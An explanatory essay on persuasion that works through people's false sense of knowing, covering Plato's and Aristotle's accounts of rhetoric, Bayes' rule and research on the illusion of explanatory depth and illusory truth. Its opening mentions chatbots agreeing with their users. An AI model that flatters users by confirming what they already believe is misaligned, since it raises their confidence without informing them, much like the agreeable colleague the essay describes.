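# Persuasion that relies on people's belief that they already know

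## How can someone be convinced without being informed?

Persuasion is the attempt to change or strengthen what somebody believes. The persuader may be a person, a newspaper or a machine, and the audience may be a crowd or one individual. Much persuasion works by giving the audience facts or arguments it lacked. In other cases, the audience already feels that it knows the subject, the persuader says what the audience expects to hear, and nobody checks the claim. Philosophers have argued about this since the fourth century BC. Psychologists and economists began studying it much later, and computer scientists joined them once chatbots began agreeing with their users.

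A woman with a cold thinks antibiotics will clear it up. She mentions this to a colleague who talks with great assurance, and he tells her that of course she needs antibiotics and that he always gets them himself. Now surer than before, she goes to ask her doctor for a prescription. But her belief is still false, because colds come from viruses and antibiotics act on bacteria.

Her mistake is common. *Public knowledge, beliefs and behaviours related to antimicrobial resistance and antibiotics* (Shields, Epton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed surveys from high-income countries. Across 13 studies, an average of 44% of respondents thought that antibiotics work against colds or flu, though single studies ranged from 13% to 86%. In eight studies, about a quarter had asked a family doctor for antibiotics. More relevant here, few people say that they don't know. In a Eurobarometer poll reported by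 Euronews (2023), 39% of respondents in the EU thought that antibiotics kill viruses and 11% said they didn't know. *Factors associated with inappropriate antibiotic use in South African communities*, a survey of 1,283 people, found that 76.5% were wrong about colds and coughs, 15.9% were right and only 7.6% chose "don't know". Some of these people must have guessed, and their answers don't show how sure they were, but about ten gave the wrong answer for each one who said they didn't know.

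Ordinary speech blurs several things that are distinct in the woman's case. Her *belief* is that her cold needs antibiotics. The *truth* of that belief depends on viruses and drugs, not on her or her colleague. Her *justification* is the support she has for the belief, and it is weak. Perhaps she once took antibiotics for a cold and felt well within a week or so, but most colds pass in about that time anyway. Her *confidence* is how sure she is, say 70% before the conversation and 90% after. Her *feeling of knowing* is her sense that the matter is settled and that she is recalling a fact rather than guessing. The conversation raised her confidence and her feeling of knowing but did not change her belief, its truth or her justification for it.

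The colleague could instead have told her, just as firmly, that antibiotics are useless for a cold because they only work in warm weather. If she believed him, she would be right that antibiotics wouldn't help, and she would avoid a needless prescription. But her reason would be nonsense, and the next confident person she met could change her mind back. So a true belief is not enough to make someone informed. People have long disputed how much more is needed, and discussions usually start with Plato's dialogues.

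### Plato on belief without knowledge

Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925) is named after a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, the art of persuasive public speaking. Gorgias tells Socrates that rhetoric is the power to persuade judges in the lawcourts, councillors, and citizens in the assembly. Socrates answers that persuasion is not unique to rhetoric, since a teacher of arithmetic also persuades pupils about odd and even numbers. He then asks what kind of persuasion the orator produces.

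Socrates then argues (at 454 in the standard page numbering) that learning something is different from coming to believe it, because beliefs can be false but knowledge can't. Yet both the learner and the believer have been persuaded, so there must be two kinds of persuasion, one that produces belief without knowledge and one that produces knowledge. Gorgias grants that speeches in court produce only belief. Socrates says this is because no speaker could teach so many people about such weighty matters in so short a time.

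This argument relies on the logical point that beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. It doesn't assume that believing feels different from knowing. A juror who has been persuaded of a falsehood may be as sure of it as a pupil is of a proof they have followed.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Gorgias boasts that he has often persuaded patients to take medicine or have surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. He claims that an orator would also beat a doctor in a contest before any assembly for the post of public physician. Under questioning from Socrates (459), he agrees that this means a crowd ignorant of medicine, since the orator would hardly be more convincing than a doctor to other doctors. Socrates concludes that a man who does not know is more convincing than a man who knows, provided that the listeners do not know either. The orator needs no grasp of the facts in any field, only a device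 that makes him *appear* to the ignorant to know more than the experts. Gorgias is not embarrassed by this and replies that it is a great convenience.

To choose the orator, the crowd in the story must be ignorant of medicine and also think itself fit to decide by listening. Ignorance alone explains only why it misses his errors. People who knew they were ignorant of medicine could ask both candidates where they had trained and whom they had cured.

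Part of Plato's answer is that rhetoric gives pleasure. Pressed for his own account of rhetoric (463–465), Socrates calls it a branch of flattery, a knack for gratifying people. He says such knacks imitate real arts. Gymnastics and medicine put the body in good condition, while cosmetics and fancy cookery produce only the look or taste of it. For the soul, sophistry (the clever arguing that Plato's rivals taught for pay) imitates lawmaking, and rhetoric imitates justice as cookery imitates medicine. A cook poses as someone who knows which foods are best for the body, and if a cook and a doctor had to compete before children, or before men with no more sense than children, the doctor would starve. Socrates objects that all such knacks aim at what is pleasant and ignore what is best, and that their practitioners cannot explain why they do what they do.

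Just before the scheme, Socrates says that many people seem to be in good bodily health when only a doctor or a trainer could see that they are not, and that the soul can be in the same state. This remark matters more for the present subject than the insult to cooks. It fairly describes the woman with the cold after her talk with the colleague, when her condition seemed good to her but wasn't.

Gorgias offers a decent reply to this comparison. Athens got its dockyards and walls on the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, both politicians and orators, and Socrates admits he heard Pericles argue for one of the walls. An assembly that listens to speeches does not always choose the cook. Gorgias's story about his brother's patients also supports him, since rhetoric persuaded them to accept the treatment they needed. Plato seems to have softened too. In *Persuasion and Moral Reform in Plato and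 Aristotle*, Klosko (1993) contrasts the *Gorgias* with the milder *Phaedrus*, where a successful speaker must know both the subject and which arguments move which kinds of soul. Klosko also points out that Socrates's own method fares badly in the *Gorgias*, where he seeks the agreement of one person at a time through patient argument but ends up talking to a man who will no longer discuss the matter with him.

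In another dialogue, the *Theaetetus* (201), Plato considers an audience that a speaker persuades of something true. Theaetetus has proposed that knowledge is true opinion, and Socrates answers with the example of the courts. Litigants have only the time allowed by a water-clock to speak about a robbery or an assault that the jurors did not see. Nobody could properly teach the jurors what happened in that time, but a speaker can persuade them, and sometimes they reach the right verdict. They then hold a true opinion without knowledge, so the two cannot be the same thing.

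The passage contains a well-known puzzle. Socrates says the jurors lack knowledge partly because the trial is too short, which suggests that a longer one would help, and partly because they were not eyewitnesses, which no trial could change. The classicist Myles Burnyeat thought these reasons inconsistent. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, replies that Socrates claims only that *some* things can be known only by seeing them, while others can be learned, given time. On this reading, the eyewitness and the learner each get the matter right through their own ability, whereas a persuaded juror's belief is the result of the speaker's ability. The woman in the second version of the story resembles the persuaded juror. She is right about antibiotics, but whatever credit is due belongs to her colleague, and she would have believed the opposite just as readily if he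 had said it.

Plato sets a high standard for knowledge. His word for it, *epistēmē*, means something stable and beyond refutation, closer to a science than to everyday knowing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* explains. The dialogue goes on to reject even true opinion backed by an account. Most people would say that a juror who had carefully weighed good testimony does know who committed the crime. Even if we count that as knowledge, convincing still differs from informing, because a persuader can produce belief that does not depend on whether the claim is true.

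A few pages before the jurors, the *Theaetetus* explains error by comparing the mind to an aviary, with pieces of knowledge flying about in it like birds. A man who wants the number eleven reaches in and catches twelve by mistake, as he might grab a ringdove instead of a pigeon, and so gets his sum wrong. Theaetetus suggests that some of the birds might be pieces of ignorance. Socrates replies that a man who catches one of those will have a false opinion but suppose that he has caught knowledge. To tell the birds apart, he would need further knowledge about which are which, and the same problem would arise for that knowledge. Socrates counts this as a defeat for the model, but as psychology it is a good explanation of why people can't confirm that they know something just by feeling that they know it.

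In Plato's *Sophist*, translated by Harold North Fowler in 1921, a visitor from Elea says that thinking one knows a thing when one does not is a kind of ignorance as weighty as all the others together. He believes it causes all the mistakes that minds make. That is surely too strong, since a person can knowingly guess and be wrong, but the argument about the orator and the doctor left out this kind of ignorance. The visitor also mentions that, according to some people, no one who thinks himself wise is willing to learn the things he thinks himself clever at. Unlike ordinary ignorance, this kind does not lead people to look for a teacher, which is why the visitor prescribes questioning before any instruction.

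### Aristotle's account and his defence of rhetoric

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* treats the same facts as a matter of technique. Its central notion is the enthymeme, which Aristotle calls a rhetorical syllogism: reasoning from premises to a conclusion, shortened for listeners who cannot follow a long chain. If a premise is familiar, the speaker need not state it, because the hearer adds it. To show that Dorieus has won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows about the crown. An enthymeme clearly may leave out a premise, though scholars disagree about whether it must, as Braet notes in *The Enthymeme in Aristotle's Rhetoric*.

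The device works equally well when the missing premise is false. "It's an infection, so you'll want antibiotics" leaves out the claim that antibiotics treat all infections, which 61% of people in the South African survey believed. Little prompts a listener to check a premise she fills in herself, because no one has stated it.

Aristotle also offers an explanation for the orator's advantage over the expert that doesn't depend on flattery. He says that uneducated speakers do better with popular audiences because they argue from common knowledge and draw obvious conclusions, whereas educated speakers lay down broad general principles. The doctor in Gorgias's contest may lose simply because his premises are too far from anything the crowd already believes.

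The chapter on maxims, or general sayings about how to live (book II, chapter 21), returns to pleasure. People love to hear a speaker state as a universal truth what they already believe from a case of their own. A man with bad neighbours will warmly agree that nothing is more annoying than having neighbours. The orator must therefore guess what the listeners believe and state it in general form. Even a worn-out maxim is useful, because everyone seems to agree with it and so people take it to be true. The man with bad neighbours now believes something about neighbours in general, though the speaker has given him no new evidence.

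These methods depend on beliefs that the audience really has, but another, in book III, chapter 7, works on people who have no belief on the matter. Aristotle complains that speechwriters use phrases like "Who does not know this?" to nauseous excess. The hearer is ashamed of being ignorant, so he agrees in order to share in what everybody else supposedly knows. In Plato's terms, this hearer starts out better off than the others because he is aware that he doesn't know, but the phrase gives him a reason to hide it.

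Despite this list of tricks, Aristotle disagrees with Plato and thinks rhetoric is useful. One of his reasons is that a person should be able to argue both sides of a question, so as to see the facts clearly and answer an unfair opponent. To the objection that a skilled speaker can do great harm, he replies that the same is true of strength, health, wealth and generalship. His most important reason is that even the most exact knowledge will not make a speaker convincing to some audiences, because arguing from knowledge is instruction, and some people cannot be instructed. With them, a speaker has to argue from notions that everybody holds.

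Dow (2024), in *Aristotle on Rhetoric and Teaching*, explains why arguing from listeners' own beliefs is more than an excuse for pandering. For Aristotle, a teacher reasons from the first principles of a science, and a learner who cannot yet see that those principles are true accepts them on the teacher's authority. Teaching cannot begin if the listener does not grant that authority. Aristotle's *Topics*, a handbook of argument, describes how to argue with such listeners from their own beliefs, not someone else's, and change their minds where they seem to be wrong.

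The woman's doctor can also start from what she already accepts, as the colleague did. Lecturing her on cell walls will probably fail, but she will readily agree that she has had colds before, that most of them went away, and that she took nothing for several of them. This can easily lead her to doubt that the antibiotics were what made her better the other time, a conclusion she did not expect to reach. Starting from an audience's opinions is not a fault in itself, because honest speakers have to do it whenever they address people who are not experts.

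Scholars dispute whether Aristotle meant rhetoric to be honest in this way. Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that he did. On his reading, rhetoric is skill in giving listeners proper grounds for conviction, so a speaker who sways a jury with irrelevant pity or anger is not practising it. Aristotle compares working on a juror's emotions to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. Other scholars read the treatise as a neutral catalogue of what works. The chapter on maxims fits awkwardly with Dow's reading. In it, Aristotle attributes the usefulness of maxims partly to listeners' lack of intelligence, and he mentions in passing a maxim suitable for urging people to kill their enemies' innocent children.

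A weaker spot in the defence is Aristotle's optimistic view that people have a sufficient natural instinct for truth, and that true things are practically always easier to prove and to believe. The surveys on antibiotics and colds suggest otherwise, at least in some countries. Everyday experience seems to support the false view that antibiotics work against colds, because people take the pills and get better. Understanding why the view is false requires a distinction between viruses and bacteria that many people have never had reason to learn. Aristotle shows that a truthful speaker must begin with what the listeners already believe, but not that speakers who do so will usually lead them to the truth.

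### Calibration and Bayes' rule

Plato and Aristotle had no way to measure the gap between conviction and knowledge. Two modern tools help with that.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone is well calibrated at the 70% level if about 70% of the statements they are 70% sure of are true, and overconfident by 20 points if only half are. If the woman with the cold holds ten beliefs about health, each with 70% confidence, and seven are true, she is perfectly calibrated. Her colleague then agrees with all ten, which raises her confidence in each to 90%. She has learned nothing and still holds the same ten beliefs, seven of them true, but she is now 20 points overconfident.

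Measuring calibration takes many judgements, since one wrong answer given with 90% confidence is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Good calibration also doesn't make a person knowledgeable. If half the statements on a list are true, someone who gives each a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing about which ones are true. Researchers therefore need to measure both how accurate people are and how well their confidence tracks their accuracy.

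The other tool, Bayes' rule, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence ought to change a probability. The probability before the evidence is the *prior*, and the probability after it is the *posterior*. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)],

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The rule is easier to follow with people than with symbols. Consider sore throats, since bacteria cause some of them and antibiotics can help with those. The figures here are invented. Of 100 patients with similar symptoms, 20 have a bacterial infection, so the prior is 20%. A doctor takes a swab from each and says "bacterial" to 18 of these 20, and also, by mistake, to 8 of the other 80. In all, 26 people hear the word, and for 18 of them it is true. A patient who hears it should therefore move from 20% to 18/26, about 69%. The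 formula gives the same result: 0.9 × 0.2 divided by (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8).

The probability changes because the doctor is nine times as likely to say "bacterial" when it is true (90%) as when it is false (10%). Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 4, which is again 69%.

The colleague takes no swabs. He likes to agree with people, and most people with a sore throat tell him that they need antibiotics, so he says "bacterial" to nine in ten of them whatever they have. Of 100 people, he says it to 18 of the 20 who have a bacterial infection and 72 of the 80 who don't. It is true for 18 of the 90 people who hear it, or 20%. The likelihood ratio is one, so the posterior equals the prior. He may use the same words as the doctor, and say them with more assurance, but they carry no information about the throat.

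A Bayesian reasoner is someone who uses this rule to revise probabilities, given their assumptions about where the evidence comes from. A listener who assumes that the colleague is as discerning as the doctor will revise her probability to 69% without making any error in her arithmetic. If all ninety of his listeners make that assumption, each will be 69% sure that they are infected, although only one in five of them is.

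## Why do people think they know more than they do?

If a listener realised how little she knew about sore throats, she would have a reason to ask the agreeable colleague how he could tell. Usually she doesn't ask, because she feels she knows roughly how these things work and what he says fits with that. Psychologists have studied such feelings since the 1970s, and the causes they have found range from the way people picture a machine to the number of times they have read a sentence.

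### The illusion of explanatory depth

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) argues that understanding something is an ability. Someone who understands a lock can mend it, predict what will happen if a pin breaks, or explain it to somebody else. People can feel that they understand something without having this ability. Ylikoski takes up a suggestion by the psychologist Frank Keil that people use this feeling as a signal to stop looking for more information. They need such a signal because nobody has time to understand everything fully, but relying on the feeling means they may stop long before they know enough.

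In 2002, Keil and Leonid Rozenblit, both at Yale University, tested how reliable the feeling is. Their paper, *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, introduced the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which is the belief that one can explain how something works in more detail than one can. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of how it works, in which each step had to cause the next. Next they answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and finally they read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski writes that after each stage, they rated again how well they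 had understood the thing at the start.

The ratings fell as they went along, by roughly one point on the seven-point scale, and many participants were surprised at their own ignorance. They had not become more ignorant in the meantime. They had only tried to produce the explanation that they thought they had. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, reports that people who try to explain a cylinder lock or a flush toilet may come up with only one or two correct components. Most people can say that pressing the handle lets water out of the tank. Fewer can say why the bowl then empties instead of filling up. (In a typical American toilet, the rush of water fills a bent pipe behind the bowl, which then acts as a siphon.)

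To test whether people simply become more modest when a researcher questions them, Rozenblit and Keil repeated the experiment with other kinds of knowledge, including facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as baking a cake, and the plots of films. If modesty were the explanation, these ratings should have fallen just as far. But there was no drop for procedures and only a small one for facts and stories, according to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also found the illusion in second and fourth graders who judged how well they understood devices.

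Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, which also help to explain why people overestimate their knowledge of mechanisms more than other kinds of knowledge. First, people confuse what they remember with what they could work out by looking. A cyclist can see how the chain runs whenever her bicycle is in front of her, so she feels that she knows it from memory. Second, explanations have levels, and understanding one can make people think they understand the levels below it. Someone who learns that the brakes stop the car may think that she also understands the brake lines and pads. Third, it is hard to tell when an explanation is complete. When you try to recall the capital of Hungary, a name either comes to mind or doesn't, but you get no such clear signal when you ask yourself how a lock works. Fourth, people rarely explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from, whereas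 someone who bakes cakes has probably ruined one.

Likewise, the woman with the cold knows that antibiotics kill germs and that germs cause colds. That is a fair description at the top level, and it feels like an explanation of why the pills should work. But one level down, "germs" covers both bacteria, which antibiotics kill, and viruses, which cause colds.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz object that participants may misread the first question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* explains how this could happen. People who ask "How does this work?" when connecting a phone to a wireless speaker want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. So a participant who gives herself a five for zips may mean only that she is good at doing them up, and her lower rating later would show that she now understands the question. Training people on the scale was supposed to prevent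 this, but it may not always succeed. Rozenblit and Keil also tried warning participants that they would have to explain things. According to Skeptophilia's *the illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post about the paper, the warning made the drop smaller but did not remove it. Misreading therefore probably accounts for some of the drop. In everyday life, though, confusing knowing how to use something with knowing how it works is itself a way of overrating what one knows. A man who has taken antibiotics many times knows how to take them and may well think he knows what they do.

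Self-ratings also don't directly measure what people know, so Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, gave people a task with right and wrong answers. In 2006 she handed 81 people, mostly prospective psychology students and their parents, a sketch of an incomplete bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She counted only errors that would seriously impair the bicycle, and 44% of people made at least one. Some drew a frame that joined the two wheels, so the bicycle couldn't steer. More than a third got the chain wrong, most often by running it around both wheels, which would make it stretch at every corner. These errors weren't due to poor drawing, since 40% also chose a wrong picture when they only had to pick one out of four.

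Lawson then told a second group that she didn't care about their drawing and wanted them to think about what the pedals and chain do. They did somewhat worse than the first group, largely because more of them were women, who made more errors in these studies. Of the people in her studies who seldom or never cycled, nearly all had once learned to, and 45% owned a bicycle. Experienced cyclists made far fewer mistakes, so the task was not unreasonably hard.

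Yet the first group had rated its knowledge of how bicycles work at an average of only 4.6 out of 7, and people who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors, so they had some awareness of their own ignorance. The average fell only to 4.5 after the task, a much smaller drop than writing explanations had caused in the Yale experiments. This may be because an impossible bicycle looks finished on paper, and nobody had told them that it wouldn't work.

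### Not noticing what is missing

In all these cases, the thing that people failed to explain was in front of them, but much of what matters to a decision never comes up. The illusion of information adequacy is the tendency to assume that whatever one happens to have heard is enough. The 2024 paper of that name, by Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, gives the example of a driver who honks at the car in front for not moving off from a stop sign, until a mother with a pushchair emerges from in front of it. The driver would have agreed that the car should wait for pedestrians, but didn't know that any were there.

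In one experiment, 1,261 Americans read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments. Some of them then said how adequate their information was, before anyone had hinted that there were other arguments.

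Readers with half the arguments rated their information as adequate as readers with all of them did. The estimated difference was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of about 0.02 either way. They also felt equally competent to decide. But their decisions depended on which half they had read. Among readers with all the arguments, 55% recommended merging. The figure was about 33 points higher among those who had read only the case for merging, and about 32 points lower among those who had read only the case against. On average, people in every group thought that most others would choose as they had. Readers with half the arguments were also more confident that they had made the best choice, at 0.71 on average against 0.65 for those with all of them.

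The adequacy scale makes the result look a little stronger than it is. It combines five judgements, including whether the article was relevant, believable and trustworthy, and an article can be all of these with half the arguments missing. Readers also answered a more direct question about whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision. The average was again about two-thirds in every group, so the main finding holds. The readers who were asked how curious they were to read a second article gave an average of 0.70, so many people who thought they knew enough would still have been glad to hear more.

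People who have seen only half the arguments can reason correctly and still be more confident than people who have seen them all. Suppose that each argument for merging doubles the odds that merging is right, and each argument against halves them. A reader who starts at even odds and sees three arguments for merging ends at 8 to 1, or about 89%. A reader who also sees three arguments against ends back at even odds. The first reader reasoned correctly from the arguments she had, but she didn't ask who chose them. A persuader who chose them could make her this confident without lying.

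Gehlbach and colleagues also predicted, wrongly, that readers who later saw the missing half would still favour their original side more than the control group did. About two-thirds of these readers kept their first recommendation, but enough switched that the groups ended up choosing much as the fully informed readers had, with 52% for merging overall. Their average confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67. This is encouraging, but the school was fictional and nobody had any stake in it. The result may not apply to the woman with the cold, who has been attached to her belief for years and whose colleague won't give her the missing information.

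### Repetition

In the *illusory truth effect*, people rate a statement as more likely to be true because they have met it before, even if no one has argued for it. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino introduced the effect in 1977. They asked students to rate the truth of 60 plausible trivia statements from 1 to 7, then to rate further lists in two more sessions at two-week intervals. Most of the statements were new each time, but some appeared in all three sessions, and the experimenters offered no evidence for any statement. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, whether they were true or false, while the ratings of the new ones did not rise in this way.

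Later researchers mostly use a shorter version, in which participants see a series of statements and then judge the truth of these and some new ones (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025). Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, gathered 182 studies with 31,184 participants, partly out of concern that journals had preferred positive results. A smaller 2010 analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues had estimated a medium-sized effect of about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

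The usual explanation is that people find a sentence easier to take in the second time and treat this ease as a sign of truth. Outside the laboratory, this is a reasonable rule. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has one true answer and many false ones, so the answer that somebody keeps running into is more likely than most to be correct. The rule fails when the repetitions all come from one speaker, since hearing a colleague say the same thing three times is no better evidence than hearing it once. Ease may also be only part of the explanation. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* fitted a mathematical model to people's response times, in which a person accumulates evidence for "true" or "false" until one side reaches a threshold. Participants read repeated statements faster, as the usual explanation predicts. For these statements, they also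 leaned towards answering "true" from the start and, when the model included their reading time, accumulated evidence for that answer more quickly.

*Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, found that repetition led people to rate statements as truer even when the statements contradicted what they knew, such as one that the short pleated skirt worn by Scots is a sari. Aristotle thought that well-worn maxims persuade because everybody seems to agree with them, but the experiments suggest that repetition alone may be enough.

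Still, 4.7 on a seven-point scale is barely on the "true" side of undecided. Most of these experiments also repeated trivia word for word within a single session, and people had no reason to care about the answers. The effect shows that repetition can make a claim seem slightly more credible without any new evidence, but not that it can make people believe any claim.

### Other people's knowledge

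The woman could look up colds on her phone, and the answer she found would probably be right, but searching can also make people overestimate what they know about other subjects. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil tested this in nine experiments, reported in *Searching for Explanations* (2015). Some participants searched the internet for answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated fields, such as the weather or the human body. People who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. The difference remained when the other participants had read the same text, and when the searches turned up nothing useful. Those who had searched also expected brain scans to show more activity in their brains.

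Fisher and his co-authors conclude that people mistake access to information for knowledge in their own heads. But people who have just searched may feel clever in general, or may count the search engine's help when they rate what they "can explain". In *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021), Adrian Ward dealt with part of this problem by asking people to predict their scores on a coming quiz, which they would have to take without outside help. Those who had just used Google for a similar quiz expected to do better than those who hadn't. Because they would not have Google for the coming quiz, they were misjudging what they had in memory.

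People overestimate what they achieve with chatbots, although it is less clear why. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes, Steeven Villa and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than an earlier sample who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. These overestimates of what a person and a chatbot achieved together might come from trusting ChatGPT too much, so they don't prove that anyone mistook its logic for their own.

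*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes related illusions about what other people understand. People may admit that they don't fully understand something but assume that the best experts do. Those who receive an explanation may also assume that the person giving it understands the matter well, and that the explanation is correct and complete. The second illusion directly benefits a persuader, because his audience can feel ignorant and still believe the matter is settled, as long as they think he understands it.

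### How general is the problem?

Results like these don't establish that everyone overrates their knowledge, or that the ignorant do so most. The popular version of this idea is the Dunning-Kruger effect, named after a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They gave students tests of logic, grammar and humour. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile, beating only about 12% of the others, but placed themselves at the 62nd. The best performers rated themselves slightly too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that bad performers lack the skills they would need to see how bad they are.

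Statistics alone can produce much of this pattern. Suppose people's guesses about their rank are only loosely related to their actual rank, and that they all flatter themselves equally, by 15 points. If each point of real rank is worth only 0.3 points in the guess, then

average guess = 50 + 15 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50).

The bottom quarter are at the 12.5th percentile on average, and the formula gives them an average guess of about 54, which is 41 points too high. The top quarter are at 87.5 and guess about 76, which is 11 points too low. A graph of these numbers would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, yet nothing in the formula makes poor performers less self-aware than good ones. This is regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. Luck on the test adds to the effect. Some people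 are in the bottom quarter only because they had a bad day, so their higher opinion of themselves is partly right.

Researchers disagree about whether regression explains the whole effect. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) compared the measured and self-rated intelligence of 929 people, using methods designed to avoid the effect of regression, and found little sign that the lowest scorers were especially poor at judging themselves. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) fitted a model in which people estimate their ability from their impression of each answer, and found that low performers were worse at telling which of their answers were right. The extra difficulty low performers have in judging themselves is therefore probably real on some tasks and much smaller than it looks in the famous graph. Still, if people's guesses follow their real rank as loosely as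 in the example, people at every skill level are poor judges of where they stand.

Education helps people judge their own knowledge better in some subjects than in others. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that more educated people accurately judged their understanding of familiar topics but overrated their understanding of the subject they had studied at university. They had not noticed how much detail they had since forgotten.

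People also sometimes underestimate themselves. Lawson's experienced cyclists apparently did, since they rated themselves slightly higher after the drawing task than before it. *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring* (Avhustiuk, Pasichnyk and Kalamazh, 2018) describes the hard-easy effect, in which people overestimate how well they do on difficult tasks and underestimate how well they do on easy ones. According to the paper, people can also overestimate their own score on a difficult task while thinking they did worse than others. Because of the hard-easy effect, researchers who use hard questions will tend to find overconfidence, and some critics think the general bias is largely a product of such methods. Ylikoski notes that this criticism does not apply to the illusion of explanatory depth, which rests on the difference between explanations and other kinds of knowledge.

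Researchers disagree about what counts as an illusion of understanding. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil argue that even scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable, but whose verbal explanation would have given wrong answers for slight variants of the problem. Heck (2026) replies in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that all explanations are incomplete, and that a scientist who treats hers as provisional is under no illusion. Heck's reply seems right. A person who says "antibiotics kill germs, as far as I know" has the same knowledge gap as someone who says it without the qualification, but she is more likely to listen to a pharmacist.

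Incomplete knowledge is unavoidable and mostly harmless. Keil points out that researchers who use brain scanners often have a very modest grasp of how the machine's signals become a picture, and rely on physicists and programmers who in turn rely on others. Ordinary people do much the same, and his experiments suggest that even young children have some sense of which fields contain real expertise. Someone who takes a prescription without understanding it is usually acting sensibly, because she has good reason to trust doctors. But people who rely on others have to choose whom to trust. Keil remarks that neuroscientists ignore astrologers' claims about the brain, however earnest the astrologer. The woman with the cold doesn't make this choice, because she thinks she already knew about antibiotics and her colleague merely agreed with her. She therefore sees no reason to wonder whether he is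 a good person to ask.

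## How can a message feel clear and true without being so?

The woman with the cold has stopped wondering about antibiotics because the matter seems clear to her, though nobody set out to make it seem that way. In *The seductions of clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen considers what a persuader could achieve by creating that feeling on purpose.

### A signal to stop thinking

Nguyen starts from much the same idea as Keil, that people cannot look into everything and so use a feeling of understanding as a signal to stop. Someone deciding how to vote could always read one more article, and practical questions are rarely settled beyond further objection.

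Nguyen uses the term *sense of clarity* for the feeling of understanding something, whether or not one does. Its opposite, confusion, keeps people investigating. He does not claim that clarity is the only signal people use to decide whether to keep investigating, or that they couldn't learn to use others.

The feeling of understanding, which signals that we can stop inquiring, also has to be fallible. A voter would have to investigate the tax system exhaustively to be certain that she fully understood it, and the point of the signal is to spare her that work. So people will sometimes have the feeling without the understanding, and anyone who can produce the feeling can end an inquiry before the inquirer finds the flaws. Nguyen compares this to stage magic, in which the magician makes the hand doing the trick look boring. The method works even better if the persuader makes some other subject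 confusing, because the audience will then focus on that instead.

Intelligent, careful people can also be misled by a feeling of clarity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person meets 100 explanations, of which 80 are sound. To her, 72 of the sound ones and 6 of the 20 unsound ones feel clear. If she accepts whatever feels clear, 72 of the 78 explanations she accepts are sound, or about 92%, which is a good result for so little effort. Now suppose that persuaders rework the unsound explanations until 18 of the 20 feel clear. She follows the same rule but now accepts 18 unsound explanations instead of 6. Because 90% of the sound explanations and 90% of the unsound ones now feel clear to her, the feeling no longer helps her tell them apart. Some philosophers attribute belief in conspiracy theories to faults of character such as gullibility. Nguyen is more sympathetic, because these people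 are misled by a rule that everybody needs.

People can change such a rule only if they notice when it fails them. Engineers whose bridges keep falling down know that something is wrong with their theory. Mistakes about morality or the causes of social problems don't have such obvious results, so Nguyen expects manipulators to do best with these subjects. The mistaken belief that antibiotics cure colds is also hard to notice, because colds pass with or without them.

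### What a manipulator imitates

Someone who understands a subject sees how its facts connect, so she can classify new cases, explain them and pass her explanations on. According to Nguyen, understanding is pleasurable partly because of the moment when the facts fit together and partly because all this is easy afterwards. A manipulator who wants people to adopt a set of ideas can therefore give them a few categories that are easy to apply, connected so that they always provide an explanation. His followers will then constantly classify and explain things, and will naturally take the ease of doing so as a sign that they understand the world.

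The imitation does not have to be complete. Nguyen compares it to a Potemkin village, a row of false house fronts that is convincing as long as nobody tries to go inside.

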